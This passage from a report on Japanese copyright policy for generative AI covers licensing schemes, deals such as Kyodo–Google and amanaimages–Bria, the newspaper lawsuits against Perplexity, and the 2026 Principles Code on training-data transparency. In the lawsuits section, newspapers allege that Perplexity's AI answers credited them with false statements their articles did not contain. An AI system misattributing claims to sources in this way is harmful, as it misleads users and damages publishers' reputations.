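Satoshi Narihara, who teaches law at Kyushu University, prefers contracts to a compensation scheme, but his account supports much of the newspapers' complaint. In *生成 AI とメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* (成原, 2025), he argues that a scheme would cost a lot to run, could not easily measure use and would bring each creator little. He thinks Western developers sign deals partly because they fear copyright lawsuits, a risk that Article 30-4 keeps low in Japan. The article's proviso gives developers some reason to pay when a newspaper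 sells a database for analysis. Narihara suggests that parliament could go further and consider withdrawing the exception from anyone who gets round a technical block, which would make it clearer to both sides when a developer needs permission.

Narihara also considers competition law. A developer with a much stronger bargaining position might break the Antimonopoly Act by forcing a newspaper to accept an extremely low fee, or none. However, he applies this argument to uses that the newspaper has a legal right to control, so it would help little with ordinary training under Article 30-4.

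### The stakeholder network

In April 2024 the Agency and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began bringing rights holders and AI companies together. Their May 2025 summary lists 45 participating organisations and companies, including the newspaper, book and magazine associations and the council of music organisations. The AI companies listed include Google, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, and Japanese developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, but not OpenAI.

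The network held six closed meetings by March 2025. The organisers ruled out debate about changing the law, because they wanted participants to exchange information and get to know each other. Licensing came up at four of the meetings:

- In April 2024, an introduction to AI technology included data licensing.
- In July 2024, participants heard about licences for companies that use copyrighted works in their internal AI systems.
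- In February 2025, they discussed contracts and partnerships between rights holders and AI companies in Japan and abroad.
- In March 2025, they heard about a project that paid participating creators for AI training.

The summary leaves out the parties' names and any prices from these meetings, so other rights holders cannot use it to judge what their works might be worth. One participant wanted a way to try licensing on a small scale. Another thought rights holders and AI companies still needed to discuss what their contracts should look like. In April 2026 the Agency said it was continuing the exchange of information, according to the intellectual property secretariat's progress report.

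### How a collective licence would work

A developer that wants a million songs cannot negotiate with every songwriter. A collective management organisation could offer them all in one contract, in four steps:

1. Owners give the organisation a mandate to license their works for training. Permission to license concerts or streaming may not be enough, and a publisher must first check that its authors have given it the right.
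2. The organisation sets a tariff. It could charge a fixed sum per work, a share of the developer's revenue, or an annual fee for the whole catalogue.
3. The developer reports which works it copied, and the organisation matches them to their owners.
4. The organisation deducts its costs and distributes the rest, either equally or according to a measure such as length or amount of use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays 1 billion yen for 5 million works. An equal split comes to 200 yen per work. If the organisation keeps 15% for its costs, the owner gets 170 yen. A songwriter with 100 songs would receive 17,000 yen, while a newspaper with 200,000 articles would receive 34 million yen. If the organisation had to spend 100 yen finding out who owned each work, that alone would use up half the fee.

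Better records would reduce this cost. The Agency has built a search system that combines rights information from different fields. It is meant to support a new procedure for works that nobody manages, which took effect in April 2026. The system could help to find owners, but could not show which works a developer had copied.

The larger difficulty is that developers usually do not need the licence. A songwriter who refuses to let the organisation license a song cannot keep it out of a lawful training set, so the organisation would have to sell something other than permission. Newspapers can offer a data feed, but many songwriters have nothing comparable to sell.

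The Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance (JAC) already runs a collective licence that covers some uses of AI. Companies with headquarters in Japan can buy it to store and share material internally, and it covers millions of works in English, Japanese and other languages. Library Learning Space (2025) reported that on 9 April 2025, JAC and RightsDirect Japan, a subsidiary of the American licensing body Copyright Clearance Center, added rights to use the works in internal AI systems. The announcement does not mention model training.

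A pharmaceutical company might use such a licence to let its researchers ask an AI system about journal articles. If the answers reproduced passages for the researchers to read, the company could not safely rely on the Article 30-4 exception, so it would have a reason to buy a licence from JAC.

### Deals for photographs and news

The photo agency amanaimages made one of the clearest Japanese deals for AI training. The interim report quotes a January 2024 *Nikkei* article about the agency's work with Bria, an Israeli AI company. The agency planned to train Bria's image model further on photographs taken in Japan so that the model could produce Japanese-looking pictures. Bria's system can identify the 100 to 300 training items that contributed most to each new picture, and amanaimages said it would share part of the customer's fee among the owners of those photographs.

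This method bases payment on a work's influence on the output, while JASRAC's Kawabe wanted developers to pay for every work they trained on. The payments are also very small. In a hypothetical case where 200 photographs contributed equally to one generated picture and their photographers shared 100 yen, each photograph would earn half a yen. The study group noted that, with current technology, only a model's developer might be able to trace individual training items. Photographers would therefore have to trust the developer's calculation.

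Kyodo News signed a contract with Google in March 2025 and has supplied its latest news since that April to improve answers in Google's Gemini app. Narihara doesn't mention a price or any right to train models on the articles.

Both agreements gave the AI company more than a crawler could collect from open web pages. One provided an agency's photographs, and the other provided a direct supply of fresh news. The agreements support the study group's view that developers will pay for quality and convenience, but they are not evidence that developers will pay for an old article or a song they can already copy for free.

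### The lawsuits against Perplexity

On 7 August 2025, three companies in the Yomiuri newspaper group sued Perplexity, an American AI search company. They alleged that it had copied articles from *Yomiuri Shimbun Online* and sent users answers that resembled them. They asked the court to order Perplexity to stop the copying, delete its copies and pay damages.

The *Asahi Shimbun* and *Nikkei* sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 26 August. They made similar copyright claims and added a claim under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. They said Perplexity had damaged their reputations by naming them as sources for false statements that their articles did not contain. In December, the *Mainichi Shimbun*, the *Sankei Shimbun* and Kyodo sent the company letters of protest, and 48 of Kyodo's member news organisations issued their own statement.

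The newspapers could win all these claims without changing the law on training. The Agency subcommittee reads Article 30-4 as not covering copying meant to reproduce an article's wording, so Perplexity might rely on Article 47-5, the exception for minor extracts. Narihara says a court would have to look at each answer, including how much of the article it used and whether the extract was only incidental to the analysis. He expects few AI answers to pass the second test. The claim about false attribution does not depend on copyright.

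A victory would still give AI search companies a stronger reason to buy licences. Newspapers would benefit most, because people use these services to find recent news. A novelist whose book was used to train a model would gain much less.

An older case suggests how newspapers might protect material that falls outside copyright. In 2005, the Intellectual Property High Court ruled against a company that had copied headlines from *Yomiuri Online* while the news was fresh and displayed them on about 20,000 websites. The court held that headlines can be an interest worth protecting, and that the copying was a civil wrong even without a breach of copyright. In 2011, the Supreme Court took a narrower approach in a dispute over North Korean films. It held that using a work the Copyright Act does not protect is normally lawful unless it harms an interest other than those the Act covers. The study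 group noted that lawyers can read the 2011 ruling as either closing off most claims like *Yomiuri*'s or leaving them open.

### The Principles Code

By late 2025 the study group was discussing a voluntary guideline on transparency, according to the minutes of its December meeting. The 12 December draft covered AI in general, but the version for public comment covered only generative AI.

The consultation, which ran from 26 December to 26 January, drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations. Some respondents said that artists were closing social media accounts to keep their work out of training sets. Companies worried that a public list of participants would make the code compulsory in practice. JANE asked which provision of Japan's 2025 AI Act the code was based on, and wanted listed companies to be allowed to use existing corporate reports instead of a new form.

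At the April hearing, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which represents Japanese content companies, described its talks with OpenAI about the video generator Sora 2. It compared Japanese rights holders facing American developers to a Little League team playing a major league one, and asked for a code that would be effective against foreign companies. The Japan Intellectual Property Association doubted that any company would volunteer information to someone preparing to sue it.

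The government revised the draft and adopted the Principles Code on 25 August 2026. Companies choose whether to accept the Code, and those that do may decline to follow a principle if they explain why. A Jiji Press headline from a week before the adoption, *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*, made the Code sound stricter than it is. The Code applies to businesses that offer generative AI to the public, including foreign ones that serve Japan. It generally excludes companies that only do research, and specialised systems that an organisation builds from its own data for its own use.

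Under Principle 1, as translated in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, companies publish an outline of their models and training data on their websites. They describe the types of data, name their crawlers and say whether they bought datasets or used someone else's crawler. They also report how they respect paywalls and robots.txt, avoid pirate sites, keep training logs and prevent infringing outputs.

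Principle 2 lets people who are taking or preparing legal action to protect their rights ask whether a company's training data includes particular web addresses. They must explain their reasons and promise to use the answer only for the stated purpose. The company only has to check information it can easily reach, and it does not have to reveal trade secrets.

Rights holders got part of what they wanted. The newspaper association had asked for the Code to cover data used in RAG, and the final text mentions it. The association also wanted owners to be able to ask whether a particular article was in the training data, wherever the developer had found it. But a footnote generally limits questions to web addresses, so an author may learn nothing about a copy on an unknown site. In comments that accompanied the Japanese recording association's, IFPI, the international body for record companies,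 asked for song titles and recording codes, and for the removal of the "easily reach" limit, but the limit stayed.

The government also kept Principle 2, which BSA had wanted it to delete. BSA still welcomed the August revision because it protected trade secrets, applied to fewer businesses and stated clearly that the Code was not binding.

Neither Principle 1 nor Principle 2 requires a company to pay for training data. The Code's introduction leaves the parties free to negotiate their own terms. A developer could therefore follow both principles by naming its crawler, describing its data and answering requests, while continuing to train on newspaper articles for free.

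The newspaper association nevertheless expects disclosure to help with contracts. Newspapers can block a crawler and offer their articles for sale if they know its name, and they can negotiate over specific material if they know what a developer has copied. The association also argued that a licence could save both sides the cost of making and answering requests.

The Code's effect depends largely on how companies use their right to explain why they are withholding information. In one of the Cabinet Office's sample disclosures, a company has licensed its model from another business but will not name it, citing a confidentiality clause and saying the information is central to its business. Officials will publish a list of companies that accept the Code but will not check what those companies write.

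### The 2026 intellectual property plan

In May 2026, officials presented a draft of the government's annual intellectual property plan. The draft called for a framework to encourage payment to creators, alongside the Principles Code. According to the minutes of the 25 May meeting, the official who introduced it did not say who would pay, for which uses, or whether payment would remain voluntary.

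The Agency was also working on a separate right for performers and record companies to be paid when others play their recordings in public. Unlike payment for training, this payment fits the Agency's theory because audiences listen to the recordings.

The draft plan also proposed ways to make rights easier to enforce. Officials wanted to let several owners pool their rights, and to consider extending to copyright a patent procedure that lets a neutral expert inspect an alleged infringer's premises. Parliament created the procedure in 2019, but no court has yet carried out an inspection. One committee member, Kuroda, wanted to find out why before the government extended the procedure. Another, Matsuyama, suggested that the threat of an inspection might already persuade companies to hand over evidence.

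Copyright owners could learn far more about a developer's training data from an inspection than from a voluntary statement on a website. But they would first need a plausible claim of infringement, which they rarely have when Article 30-4 permits the training.
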